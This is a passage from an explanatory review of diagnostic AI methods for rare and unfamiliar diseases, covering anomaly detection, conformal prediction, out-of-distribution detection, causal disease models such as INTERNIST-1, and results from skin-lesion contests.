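Dippel and colleagues trained their program without any cases of uncommon stomach or colon disease. In their approach, called anomaly detection, the program learns what common findings look like and flags anything that differs from them as suspect.

A scanned tissue slide is too large for a network to process whole, so the program cuts it into small patches, scores each one and averages the highest-scoring tenth. Suppose a slide has 200 patches, of which 20 contain tumour and score 0.9 while the rest score 0.1. Averaging all the patches would give 0.18, but averaging the top tenth gives 0.9.

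The researchers scored the patches in two ways. The first is close to an exemplar system, because it embeds a patch and measures its distance to the nearest stored patches of common findings. The second, called outlier exposure, trains an ordinary network to tell patches of common findings from patches of other organs, such as the prostate, kidney and liver, which stand in for diseases absent from its training data.

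The training slides came from the Charité hospital in Berlin, which supplied 1,973 slides with common findings. The test added 200 slides with uncommon findings, half from the stomach and half from the colon. Outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 95.0% for the stomach and 91.0% for the colon. The best nearest-neighbour version, which used a gallery of ordinary tissue, did almost as well, with 94.9% and 89.8%. On slides from a Munich hospital with a different scanner, outlier exposure scored 94.5% and 85.9% without retraining.

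These figures are much better than those for skin, partly, perhaps, because tissue slides vary less than home-camera-quality photographs of skin, which differ in body part, background and lighting. The choice of stand-ins also made a large difference. In one comparison, the colon AUROC was 91.5% with the full set of stand-ins from the Charité, 82.7% with public slides of cancers from other organs, and 52.2%, little better than guessing, with everyday photographs. A network can tell a tissue slide from an everyday photograph without learning anything about tissue.

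A program with a high AUROC may still be able to clear few cases automatically when a miss is unacceptable. The table shows what share of cases it could clear as having only common findings, depending on how many of the uncommon ones it had to catch.

| Uncommon cases caught | Stomach cases cleared | Colon cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% | 4.2% |
| 99% | 51.9% | 5.0% |
| 95% | 72.9% | 38.2% |

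Much of the program's difficulty with colon cases comes from pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discolouration, and intestinal spirochaetosis, a bacterial infection that even pathologists usually need a special stain to see. If these two conditions are excluded, the program could clear 22.3% of colon cases and still catch every remaining uncommon one.

The researchers set these thresholds on the same slides they used to count the cases caught, so a hospital using them on new patients should expect to miss some. The sample is also too small to establish perfect safety, because even a threshold fixed in advance that missed none of 100 uncommon cases could have a true miss rate of about 3%.

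### Prediction sets with a guarantee

With all these methods, someone has to pick the threshold. Conformal prediction computes it from data instead. The program gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses, and the set is guaranteed to contain the true one for at least a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. The method works with any classifier, including prototype and exemplar systems.

The developers first set aside n diagnosed patients whom they did not use for training. For each one they compute s(x, y), a number for how badly patient x fits their true disease y. In an exemplar system this could be the distance to the nearest stored case of that disease. They sort the n numbers from smallest to largest and take the one at position

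⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the error rate they will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 patients and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest. Call it q. The set for a new patient contains every disease that fits at least that well:

C(x) = {k : s(x, k) ≤ q}

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the misfit between that patient and their true disease is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true disease is in the set. This guarantee holds even if the network is poor, although a poor network produces larger sets.

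Suppose q is 2 in the earlier example with two diseases on a page. The atypical B patient at (1, 2.5) gets the set {B}, which is correct. The patient at (1, 10) is more than 2 units from every stored case and gets an empty set, which amounts to a refusal. The patient at (0.5, 0.2), whose disease was not in the training data but looks just like A, gets the set {A}, which is wrong but looks as trustworthy as any other set.

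The 90% guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients are typical and 50 are atypical. If the set contains the right disease for 893 of the typical patients and 7 of the atypical ones, the guarantee holds, with 900 of the 1,000 covered, but the set omits the right disease for 86% of the atypical patients. Misses tend to concentrate in this group because its members fit their true disease badly.

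Developers can instead compute a separate q for each disease, which guarantees 90% coverage on average among the patients with that disease. The sets for its atypical patients can still miss the correct diagnosis more often than that. This method also needs at least nine set-aside patients per disease. With fewer, the position in the formula is larger than n, and the guarantee holds only if every patient's set includes that disease. About half of the disorders in the GestaltMatcher comparison had six patients or fewer in total, so a clinician would get hundreds of disorders in every set. There is no guarantee for an untrained disease, because no set can contain it.

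### Tests on hospital records

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) report the least encouraging test of refusal on medical records. They trained ordinary neural networks to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using records of each patient's first 48 hours from two large American databases. They left one group of patients out of the training data at a time, such as newborns, emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, and checked whether various uncertainty scores identified that group as new.

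The scores clearly distinguished only the newborns. They were barely better than guessing at identifying emergency admissions, and predictions of death were also worse for these patients. The AUROC was between 71% and 74%, compared with about 85% for patients in general. A hospital that relied on such a system would have received poor predictions for emergency admissions without any warning.

When the researchers multiplied a randomly chosen measurement by up to 10,000, most of the networks became more confident, for much the same reason that the prototype rule classifies the patient at (1, 10) with such high confidence. Two simple density models, which estimate how common a combination of measurements is in the training data, detected the corrupted values but failed on most of the left-out groups. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that these patients are scattered among the others, even though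 many of their measurements differ on average. None of the scores was a distance to a class centre or a stored case, so the study is indirect evidence about resemblance classifiers.

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021), had better results. It trained density models on intensive-care records from Amsterdam and tested them on patients with COVID-19, which was absent from the training data. Three of the models had an AUROC above 70%. A normalizing flow, which learns a reversible transformation of the data into a simple bell-shaped distribution, exceeded 90%. Unfamiliarity scores therefore do not always fail on medical records.

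The flow also exceeded 90% for patients whom doctors only suspected of having COVID-19. It may have been responding partly to changes in care or record-keeping during the pandemic, in which case a new disease without such changes could be harder to detect. Zadorozhny and colleagues also warn that when a disease has few training cases, the score can wrongly flag new patients with it as unfamiliar. A system that refuses unfamiliar patients may therefore turn away those with rare diseases it was trained on.

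### Tests on medical images

Anthony and Kamnitsas tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could flag unfamiliar chest X-rays. In one test, they trained ordinary networks on X-rays without medical devices and tested them on patients with pacemakers. In the other, they trained on men and tested on women. In both tests, the distance had an AUROC between 55% and 57% at the last layer before the output, where most researchers apply it, and between 72% and 76% at the best layer. But the best layer depended on what was unfamiliar about the image, which a developer can't know in advance. Neither test involved an untrained disease, so they show only how sensitive the score is to the layer where it is measured.

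Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, evaluated 40 detection methods, including some on skin images with ink marks that the classifier had never seen. The Mahalanobis distance detected red ink, which is similar in colour to the lesions, far better than black ink.

The distance formula helps explain this because it divides each squared difference by the variance of the training cases in that direction. If the training images vary widely along the direction in which black ink shifts the embedding, even a large shift adds little to the distance. Anthony and colleagues found that colour differences tended to lie along high-variance directions. A plainly visible difference can therefore leave a patient's score almost unchanged.

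*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 scores on 14 sets of medical images, again using ordinary networks. For images fairly close to the training data, the average AUROC was 78.6% for the Mahalanobis distance, 71.6% for nearest-neighbour distance and 53.2% for plain confidence. Distance did better than confidence here, but the class-centre distance did worse than confidence on skin conditions absent from training, so neither ranking is safe to assume for a new system.

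A classifier can be more confident about unfamiliar inputs than familiar ones. A network for identifying surgical instruments assigned an average probability of 79% to its "grasper" label on familiar images, but 94% when it gave that label to images of unfamiliar robotic instruments.

The best score in that comparison, which averaged 96.1%, combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers, including early ones that respond to edges and colours. It separated familiar from unfamiliar tissue slides almost perfectly when the unfamiliar slides had a different cell type, species, scanner and institution. It did much worse when only the cell type differed, which suggests that much of its success came from recognising where an image was made.

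*Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports a favourable result that needs similar caution. Its flow-based detector had an average AUROC of 90.2% on images close to the training data and 100% on distant ones. However, the close images included a separate collection of chest X-rays, and telling one collection from another is easier than telling two diseases apart within the same clinic.

Developers can also make distance scores worse while trying to improve the classifier. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, studied skin-lesion networks trained to hide the difference between a familiar image source and a new one, a technique meant to help a classifier work across hospitals. Distances to class centres and to nearest cases then distinguished new images from familiar ones with AUROCs of about 40%, worse than guessing, because the new images were typically closer to a class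 centre.

The embeddings still contained information about the source, because simple classifiers trained on them could tell the sources apart with AUROCs between 72% and 81%. But these classifiers needed labelled examples from both sources, which don't exist for a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Since the training was designed to hide this difference, the result doesn't show that distance scores would fail as badly on networks trained in the usual way, or on diseases absent from the training data.

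### When the new disease looks like a listed one

Distance works best for patients who are far from all the training data. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) reached this conclusion early on in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, using X-rays, retinal images and tissue slides. They found that detectors which did well on some kinds of unfamiliar image failed on images very close to the training data, and they advised users to watch for these.

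A better formula for the score can't fully solve this, because any score computed from the embedding gives the same value to two patients at the same point. It therefore can't separate a look-alike, such as the earlier patient at (0.5, 0.2), from ordinary cases of the listed disease at that point. Ordinary training makes such overlaps more likely because it favors only features that separate the listed diseases. For example, if a scale pattern distinguishes psoriasis from an unlisted disease but doesn't help tell psoriasis from eczema, the network may learn to ignore it.

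Dippel and colleagues cite a test in which a classifier trained to distinguish two types of lung cancer received slides of cancers from outside the lung. It confidently assigned 21.5% of them to one of its two types, even though its developers had built it to estimate its own uncertainty.

Dippel and colleagues had the same problem with colon tissue, which changes gradually from normal to low-grade adenoma (a benign growth), then to high-grade adenoma and cancer. Small patches from different stages can look very similar, so a program trained to treat low-grade adenomas as ordinary might accept high-grade ones too. The researchers therefore left low-grade adenomas out of the training data, although these made up about a third of the common colon slides. Low-grade adenomas still received low scores, because patches of them also look like normal tissue. This worked, but the researchers had to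 know in advance which dangerous disease resembled which common one.

Outlier classes deal with the problem more directly because they change the embedding. Training a network to separate psoriasis from 68 rare conditions favors keeping features it would otherwise discard, and some of those features may also distinguish conditions it has never seen. This probably explains part of the improvement in the skin study. Outlier classes can't help when two diseases look identical in a photograph, so the clinician then needs other information, such as a biopsy or the patient's history.

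A strict threshold can also turn away patients whom an exemplar system would diagnose correctly, such as the atypical B patient in the earlier example.

### What a partial detector is worth

Defenders of refusal reply that a detector can be useful without catching everything. A closed-set classifier that never refuses will misdiagnose every patient with a disease it wasn't trained on, so each one the detector catches is an improvement. In *AI in medicine*, a statement from LMU Munich, which took part in the biopsy study, the pathologist Frederick Klauschen estimates that the system could automatically diagnose around a quarter to a third of cases and help doctors decide which of the rest to look at first. The stomach results support this modest claim better than the colon results do.

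The value of a partial detector depends on how many patients it refuses needlessly. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have a disease the classifier was not trained on. A lenient detector catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980. A strict detector catches 95% and wrongly flags 30%.

| | No refusal | Lenient detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 0 | 114 | 313 |
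| Rightly flagged | 0 | 16 | 19 |
| Needlessly flagged | 0 | 98 | 294 |
| Untrained diseases missed | 20 | 4 | 1 |

Most flags are false alarms with either detector because so few patients have diseases missing from the training data. About one flag in seven is correct with the lenient detector, and about one in sixteen with the strict one. Switching to the strict detector catches three more of these patients but adds 196 needless refusals, or about 65 for each extra patient caught.

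If a missed disease does harm M and a needless refusal does harm R, the lenient detector is better than no refusal when 16M is greater than 98R, so a miss must be at least about six times as bad as a needless refusal. The strict detector beats the lenient one only when a miss is more than about 65 times as bad, which could be true of an aggressive cancer but hardly of a harmless rash. Guha Roy and colleagues chose to count a miss as only twice as bad, and with that weighting this clinic would do better not to refuse anyone.

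The calculation somewhat understates the case for refusal, because it counts every flagged patient with a listed disease as a needless referral. The classifier would have misdiagnosed some of these patients, who may benefit from seeing a clinician instead. How much they benefit depends on what happens after the refusal, including how long they wait.

The answer also depends on how many patients are unfamiliar. In a clinic where 220 of 1,000 patients have a disease the classifier was not trained on, roughly the share of rare conditions in the skin collection, the lenient detector would catch 176 of them and needlessly flag 78 other patients. If a missed patient again counts twice as much as a needless flag, the detector would reduce the weighted error total from 220 to 83.

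## The case for reasoning from causes

A refusal protects a patient from a wrong diagnosis but leaves them without a diagnosis. People who favour causal disease models think that software could often do better, because diagnosis means identifying what is causing a patient's findings (symptoms, signs and test results). The combination of findings can be new, as long as known diseases could produce it.

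Suppose one disease causes a rash and joint pain, and another causes a cough and weight loss. A patient with both diseases has four findings, and an exemplar system may have no stored case that shares more than two of them. The nearest case would be far away, so a system with an unfamiliarity score might well give no diagnosis. A causal disease model describes each disease separately and can combine the descriptions.

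The argument also applies to patients with a single disease. Suppose a disease has five possible findings and produces each of them, independently, in 60% of patients. Only about 8% of patients have all five, while 23% have exactly two. There are 32 possible combinations, including no findings, and a gallery of six patients can hold at most six of them. An exemplar system has to match the rest by their similarity to stored patients, but a causal disease model can compute the probability of all 32 from the probabilities of the five findings.

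Software of this kind is older than the neural networks behind GestaltMatcher. INTERNIST-1, a University of Pittsburgh program from the 1970s, covered more than 500 diseases of internal medicine. It gave each disease points for the findings that the disease could explain and subtracted points for important findings that it could not (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982, *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*). Once a disease was far enough ahead of its rivals, the program set aside the findings that this disease explained and started again on the rest, so it could diagnose several diseases in one patient. Its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), used the same knowledge in quick tools for clinicians, such as a list of findings that a suspected diagnosis should produce but the patient lacks. *Integrating Case-Based and Causal Reasoning*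 (Koton, 1988) describes CASEY, which combined stored cases with a causal model of the heart. Even so, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that few if any programs had an active role as consultants to physicians.

### How a causal disease model works

In *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) used a three-layer model of risk factors, diseases and symptoms. Each item is either present or absent, and arrows run from causes to effects. Smoking, for example, might have arrows to both emphysema (a lung disease) and angina (chest pain from the heart), which would each have arrows to the symptoms they can produce. A team of doctors and epidemiologists took the frequency of each disease and risk factor from population data, and used medical sources and doctors' judgment to estimate how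 often a disease produces a symptom.

A symptom with ten possible causes could need 1,024 separate probabilities, one for each combination of causes. The noisy-OR rule avoids this. Each disease that the patient has gets one chance to produce the symptom, independently of the others, and the symptom appears if at least one of them succeeds. Write λᵢ for the probability that disease i fails to produce the symptom, and λ₀ for the probability that causes outside the model fail to produce it. Then

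P(symptom absent) = λ₀ × Π λᵢ, multiplied over the diseases the patient has

Suppose one disease produces a cough 60% of the time, another 50% of the time, and unlisted causes 2% of the time. A patient with both diseases has no cough with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.98, or 0.196, and therefore has a cough about 80% of the time. For ten listed causes, this method requires only eleven numbers, one for each cause and one for all unlisted causes together.

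The allowance for unlisted causes is called a leak. In an earlier version of the study, *Counterfactual diagnosis* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2019), every symptom has its own leak, so the symptom can appear even when the patient has none of the diseases in the model. Diseases have leaks too, because people sometimes get a disease without any of the listed risk factors.

The noisy-OR rule can't represent a symptom that appears only when two diseases occur together. It also can't represent a disease or treatment that suppresses a symptom, as when a painkiller hides a fever. Richens and colleagues accept that real causes interact but treat independence as a good approximation. It may be a worse approximation for atypical patients, because a treatment or an interaction between two diseases can be what makes them atypical. Koton describes a similar restriction as CASEY's most serious limitation.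 Its heart model could not represent two conditions that jointly cause a third.

### Ranking by probability and ranking by cause

Richens and colleagues object to using such a model to rank diseases by their probability given the patient's findings, because a disease can be probable without being responsible for the symptoms. In their example, an elderly smoker reports chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among elderly smokers, so the patient may well have it, but it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms. A good doctor would suggest something like angina.

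They argue that a score for ranking diseases should rise with the probability that the patient has the disease. It should also be zero for a disease that cannot cause any of the patient's symptoms, and higher for diseases that explain more of them. Probability alone meets only the first requirement. They propose expected disablement, which is the number of present symptoms that would be expected to vanish if someone cured the disease:

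E(D) = Σ P(symptom s would vanish if D were cured | all findings), summed over the patient's present symptoms

An invented example shows the difference. A patient has one symptom and belongs to a group in which 30% of people have emphysema, which cannot cause the symptom, and 0.5% have a rare disease that causes it 80% of the time. Other causes produce the symptom in 2% of people.

Among 100,000 people from this group, the rare disease affects 500 and produces the symptom in 400 of them. Unlisted causes produce it in 2,000 people, including 8 of those 400, so 2,392 people have the symptom. About 30% of them have emphysema, the same share as in the whole group, because nothing in this example links emphysema to the symptom. The rare disease is present in 402 of the 2,392, or 16.8% (the 400, plus 2 whose symptom comes only from an unlisted cause).

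Curing the rare disease would remove the symptom in 392 people. The other 8 would still have it from an unlisted cause. The expected disablement is therefore 392 / 2,392, or 0.164. Curing emphysema would not remove the symptom in anyone, so its expected disablement is 0.

| | Probability given the symptom | Expected disablement |
|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 0.30 | 0 |
| Rare disease | 0.168 | 0.164 |

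Ranking by probability puts emphysema first, and ranking by expected disablement puts the rare disease first.

Only 2% of people without the rare disease have the symptom, but the chance that it would remain if this patient were cured is higher. This patient already has the symptom, which makes it much more likely that an unlisted cause is active. To account for this, the calculation first updates the probabilities of all the hidden chance events in light of the findings. It then switches the disease off and works out which symptoms would remain if those chance events stayed the same.

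Richens and colleagues tested a second score, expected sufficiency, which is the number of present symptoms we would expect to remain if we removed every cause except the disease in question. In the example, it is 400 / 2,392, or 0.167, for the rare disease and zero for emphysema. The two scores gave almost identical results in their study.

The two ways of ranking often agree once a patient has several symptoms. Suppose the same patient has a second symptom, which the rare disease also causes 80% of the time and unlisted causes produce 2% of the time. The rare disease's probability rises to 89%, while emphysema stays at 30%, so ranking by probability now also puts the rare disease first. Its expected disablement is 1.74 of the two symptoms. Causal ranking therefore matters most when the patient has few findings or when several diseases are probable for reasons unrelated to the symptoms.

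### Getting the direction of the cause right

A diagnostic model needs to represent what causes what, as well as which findings go with which diseases. When Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult published cases, its most frequent error, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case the program diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver disease, and attributed the patient's low potassium to it. Low potassium can help bring on encephalopathy, so the program had reversed cause and effect, and it did not look for whatever had lowered the potassium. Its profile for each disease mixed predisposing factors with effects.

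INTERNIST-1 also counted related findings twice. People with high blood levels of conjugated bilirubin, a bile pigment, usually have bilirubin in their urine too, but the program gave a disease separate credit for explaining each finding. Miller and colleagues proposed adding an intermediate state, abnormal bilirubin metabolism, that would account for both, so that a disease would get credit once, for causing that state. Patil, Szolovits and Schwartz (1981), in *Causal Understanding of Patient Illness in Medical Diagnosis*, likewise thought that early programs made too little use of causal relationships. After studying how clinicians worked, they began building a program that would consider a case at several levels of detail.

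Data from hospital records can also mislead a program about causes. Richens and colleagues cite a study in which asthmatic patients with pneumonia received more aggressive treatment and so died less often. A program that learned only the correlation would count asthma as protective, and doctors who relied on it might treat these patients less aggressively.

Advocates of causal reasoning disagree about whether clinicians imagine cures. Strobl (2023), in *Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease*, argues that clinicians look for the root cause in the facts of a patient's history, without imagining any change to those facts. In one example, a man becomes depressed after his wife dies suddenly, drinks heavily and develops cirrhosis. His grandmother also had depression. The physician identifies his wife's death as the root cause because it makes cirrhosis much more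 likely than in a typical person, whereas the grandmother's depression makes little difference. If the patient's history gives him a 12% chance of cirrhosis, and that chance would average 2% with a typical person's value for that one event, the event contributes ten percentage points.

Strobl's paper is theoretical and does not test the method on patients. The two accounts also differ somewhat in purpose, since expected disablement is meant to identify the disease causing the symptoms, while Strobl's score is meant to identify the event that caused the disease. Either could be useful in software even if clinicians don't reason that way.

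### Leaving a symptom unexplained

In the one-symptom example, the causal ranking puts the rare disease first, but the disease probably isn't the explanation. An unlisted cause is active in 2,000 of the 2,392 people with the symptom, a probability of 0.836. A program could report this figure and label the symptom "unexplained". This would be more informative than an unfamiliarity score because it would show the clinician which finding still needs a cause. Such a warning would have helped when Protos matched the patient with noise-damaged hearing to a person with normal hearing.

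The warning is less reliable when an unlisted disease causes several symptoms at once. Each symptom has its own leak, so the model treats unlisted causes of two symptoms as a coincidence. In the two-symptom example, the probability of this coincidence in people without the rare disease is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. The probability that an unlisted cause produced either symptom falls from 84% to 13%.

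Suppose an unlisted disease is as common as the rare one and produces the same two symptoms equally often. The correct probability for the listed disease would be about 47%, but the model would still give 89%. The patient at (0.5, 0.2), whose untrained disease looked like disease A, presented much the same problem. Causal reasoning can separate the two diseases only if the model includes the unlisted one or the patient has a further finding that the listed one does not explain.

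A model's list of diseases can have many gaps. Miller and colleagues considered 42 published cases for their test of INTERNIST-1, but excluded 23 because the program's knowledge base lacked at least one of the major diagnoses. They estimated that the program covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses of internal medicine. If a difficult case involves three diagnoses and each has a 75% chance of being covered, the chance that the program covers all three is only 42%. On the 19 cases it fully covered, it correctly identified 25 of 43 major diagnoses, compared with 28 for the hospital's clinicians and 35 for the experts who discussed the cases.

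### A test on 1,671 written cases

The 2020 study tested whether causal ranking works better than ranking by probability. A panel of doctors wrote 1,671 short descriptions of invented patients, and other doctors checked that they were realistic. Richens and colleagues then ranked the possible diseases for each patient both ways, using the same disease model. The results in the table are for expected sufficiency.

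| How common the disease is | Cases | Causal ranking placed it higher | Same position | Probability ranking placed it higher | Average position by probability | Average position by cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 131 | 20 (15.3%) | 109 | 2 | 2.85 | 2.50 |
| Common | 413 | 80 (19.4%) | 326 | 7 | 2.71 | 2.32 |
| Uncommon | 546 | 135 (24.7%) | 402 | 9 | 3.72 | 3.01 |
| Rare | 353 | 103 (29.2%) | 241 | 9 | 4.35 | 3.72 |
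| Very rare | 210 | 69 (32.9%) | 137 | 4 | 5.45 | 4.38 |
| Extremely rare | 18 | 5 (27.8%) | 13 | 0 | 4.22 | 3.56 |

The study's main claim about rare diseases is that the causal method gave a better diagnosis in 29.2% of cases of rare disease and 32.9% of cases of very rare disease. A diagnosis counted as better if the true disease ranked higher on the causal list than on the probability list, even by one place, so these figures are not percentage-point gains in accuracy. On average, the true disease moved up 0.63 places for rare diseases and 1.07 for very rare ones. However, the causal ranking seldom did worse, and its advantage mostly grew as diseases became rarer.

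Causal ranking improved the first answer less than the rest of the list. It raised top-1 accuracy across all cases by 2.5% and left the true disease out of lists of more than five diseases about 30% less often. The longer list matters to a clinician deciding which tests to order.

The researchers also compared both methods with 44 doctors, who each diagnosed at least 50 of the cases. The doctors could list as many diseases as they liked and named 2.58 per case on average. For each case, the program's list was the same length as the doctor's, and an answer counted as correct if it included the true disease. Average accuracy was 71.4% for the doctors, 72.5% for the probability ranking and 77.3% for the causal ranking (77.2% with expected disablement). The causal ranking was at least as accurate as 33 of the 44 doctors, and for 20 of them this held at 95% confidence.

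These results support causal ranking, since only the ranking method differed. They don't show that causal models are better than diagnosis by resemblance, because both methods queried the same causal disease model and the study did not include a prototype or exemplar classifier.

The study also provides little evidence about atypical patients. Richens and colleagues describe such written cases as simulating a typical patient with the disease. The true disease was always on the program's list, so the test did not cover diseases missing from the model, and it did not check whether a program can usefully report a symptom as unexplained. The study therefore left largely untested the central promise of causal reasoning, that it can explain a combination of findings nobody has seen before.

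The comparison with doctors gave each side an advantage. Where possible, the symptoms in the written cases matched those in the model, so the program did not have to interpret a patient's own words. The doctors, however, could read additional case notes that the program did not receive. All three researchers worked for Babylon Health, the company developing the method, although according to the 2019 version, the tested model was not the one in the company's product at the time. Other researchers have since tested causal and knowledge-based systems on rare and atypical patients.

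### The work of writing down causes

Developers can add a disease to a causal model without any training cases by taking the facts from published reports. This is an advantage for rare diseases, but the work can be slow. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that one disease usually took two to four weeks of full-time reading. Contributors listed a finding only if at least two separate groups had reported it. The knowledge base eventually took about 50 person-years to build.

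At that rate, the 7,000 or more known rare genetic disorders would take roughly 300 to 600 person-years. Language models could presumably do much of the reading now, but someone would still have to check the result, and the models couldn't supply evidence that doesn't exist. Miller notes that the literature on an extremely rare disorder may contain only isolated case reports, so estimates of how often it causes each finding rest on the same few patients that an exemplar system would store.

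More detailed causal models are harder still to build and run. The Pittsburgh group's first program searched through a deep network of causes in the body, and its developers abandoned it after a year because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. It also could not reach an answer when a patient had two independent diseases or a stray finding that no disease explained, although causal reasoning is supposed to help such patients. After a decade of effort, Jack Myers, the physician who led the medical work, said he did not have another person-century of work left in him and gave up on a richer version that would have tracked timing and severity.

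The 2020 method needs much less computation, but its exact formula still has one term for every subset of the symptoms the patient has. Ten symptoms give 1,024 terms, and twenty give about a million.

### Using stored cases and causes together

CASEY avoided much of this computation by starting from a stored case that resembled the new one. It then used a causal model of the heart to check whether the differences mattered. In Koton's example, the program matched a new patient, Oprah, to a stored patient, Mary. The explanation of Mary's case included a thickened left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber), which the program had inferred from a strain pattern on her electrocardiogram. Oprah did not have that pattern, but she had two other findings that the model linked to the same condition. CASEY kept the thickened ventricle in the explanation and replaced the strain pattern with those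 two findings as evidence.

An ordinary exemplar system would have rated Oprah as less similar to Mary because she lacked the strain pattern. CASEY could determine that this difference had no effect on the diagnosis. It could also reject a close match because of a single difference that the old explanation could not account for. If it rejected the match, or found no similar patient, it worked out an explanation from the heart model alone.

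The stored cases also filled gaps in the model. The heart model did not include a patient's age or sex, although both are related to heart disease. CASEY could learn those associations from its cases. When a patient had findings outside the model's scope, CASEY could explain those the model covered and leave the rest unexplained.

In *Reasoning About Evidence in Causal Explanations* (Koton, 1988), adapting an old explanation gave the same solution as building a new one from the heart model, with about a hundredth of the effort on average. That is a good result for speed, but the matching solutions show only that two ways of using the model agree. If the model left out the patient's disease, adapting an old explanation would not correct the omission.

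## How accuracy changes on patients unlike the training cases

Whether to improve a system's matching, have it refuse some patients or give it a causal model depends partly on how much accuracy it loses on unusual patients. Whether its stated confidence falls along with its accuracy also matters, because a drop in confidence would show clinicians which answers to check. Few studies have measured either change in true prototype or exemplar systems. Most used ordinary neural networks, which are closely related to prototype systems.

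### What ordinary networks share with prototype systems

The last layer of an ordinary network stores a list of numbers wₖ and a constant bₖ for each disease. A patient with embedding z gets the following score for disease k:

wₖ·z + bₖ

The network then converts the scores into probabilities as the prototype rule does. Since z·z cancels, the prototype rule's score for disease k is 2cₖ·z − cₖ·cₖ, which is the ordinary formula with wₖ = 2cₖ and bₖ = −cₖ·cₖ. A prototype classifier is therefore an ordinary last layer whose weight vectors wₖ come from averages of patients.

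Results from a bone-health classifier offer a rough check on how much this difference matters. *ProtoMedX* (2025) describes a true prototype system that combines an image with a table of clinical data. It classifies each patient by a weighted vote of the three nearest learned prototypes, with nearer ones counting for more. Its accuracy was 89.8%, compared with 89.6% for an ordinary last layer. The two could still differ on unusual patients, who have little effect on overall accuracy.

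The parallel between ordinary networks and prototype systems is limited. Ordinary training can set wₖ to any value that helps separate the listed diseases, so wₖ need not point towards an average patient. Exemplar systems differ even more from ordinary networks, because one of their stored cases may resemble an atypical patient. Results from ordinary networks are therefore better evidence about prototype systems than about exemplar systems.

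### Skin lesions from new clinics and of untrained kinds

The largest comparisons between ordinary networks and doctors come from public contests run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. Contestants classify photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that cuts out reflections from the skin.

In *Comparison of the accuracy of human readers versus machine-learning algorithms*, Tschandl, Codella and colleagues compared 139 algorithms from the 2018 contest with 511 human readers. Each image showed one of seven categories of lesion, all represented in the 10,015 training images. In batches of 30 images, the readers averaged 17.9 correct answers and the algorithms 19.9. The top three algorithms led the human experts by 11.4 percentage points on images from sources that had supplied training data, but by only 3.6 points on images from other sources. Tschandl and colleagues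 attribute the smaller lead to the algorithms losing accuracy, though it could also mean that the experts found those images easier.

*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2019 contest, which added diseases that were missing from the training data. The organisers supplied 25,331 training images of eight diseases from hospitals in Vienna and Barcelona. The 8,238 test images covered these eight diseases and a ninth, untrained group that included scars, eczema, psoriasis and infections. Contestants knew this group would appear and had to label its images as untrained. For comparison, 18 dermatologists gave 2,460 ratings of 1,269 test images.

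| True category | Experts correct | Average algorithm correct | Top three algorithms correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actinic keratosis | 43% | 44% | 83% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Benign keratosis | 48% | 37% | 43% |
| Dermatofibroma | 50% | 33% | 73% |
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Mole (naevus) | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65% | 31% | 62% |
| Vascular lesion | 83% | 46% | 79% |
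| Untrained diseases | 26% | 6% | 1% |

The top three algorithms were more accurate than the experts on five of the eight diseases in the training data. The average algorithm was more accurate than the experts on only three, and on one of those by a single point. The experts did better on images of other diseases, recognising 26% of them as belonging to none of the eight, compared with 6% for the average algorithm and 1% for the top three. But the experts still missed most of these images, so a dermatologist looking only at the photograph would not have been a reliable safeguard.

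The algorithms' mistakes would also have had consequences, because the top 25 labelled 47.1% of the untrained images as malignant, although most of these images showed harmless inflammation and scars. Basal cell carcinoma accounted for 32.4 percentage points of this, melanoma for 7.8 and squamous cell carcinoma for 6.9. Combalia and colleagues suggest that colour was the reason, since basal cell carcinomas are pink and so are most of the untrained lesions. This explanation fits the labels given to different lesions. The top 25 labelled 44% of scars as basal cell carcinoma, but their most common label for normal variants, which include patches of darker skin, was melanoma, at 31%.

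Some teams tried to prepare their models for the untrained group. The best-performing team trained its model on outside images of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes, but the model identified only 1.6% of the untrained images. Guha Roy and colleagues had much more success with outlier classes, but the rare conditions they used for training came from the same collection as the test images. Training on a few conveniently available types of outside image is probably not enough to prepare a model for conditions it has not seen.

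The balanced accuracy of the contest's best algorithm fell from 82.0% on the older Vienna benchmark to 58.8% on the Barcelona images, which the organisers chose to be more like those in a clinic. Diseases missing from the training images explain only a small part of this drop. Across all submissions, median balanced accuracy was 68% on the Vienna images, 49% on the Barcelona images of trained diseases, and 42% when the untrained group was included. Averaging in a ninth group with an accuracy close to zero would produce about the same fall from 49% to 42%, since 49% × 8/9 is about 44%.

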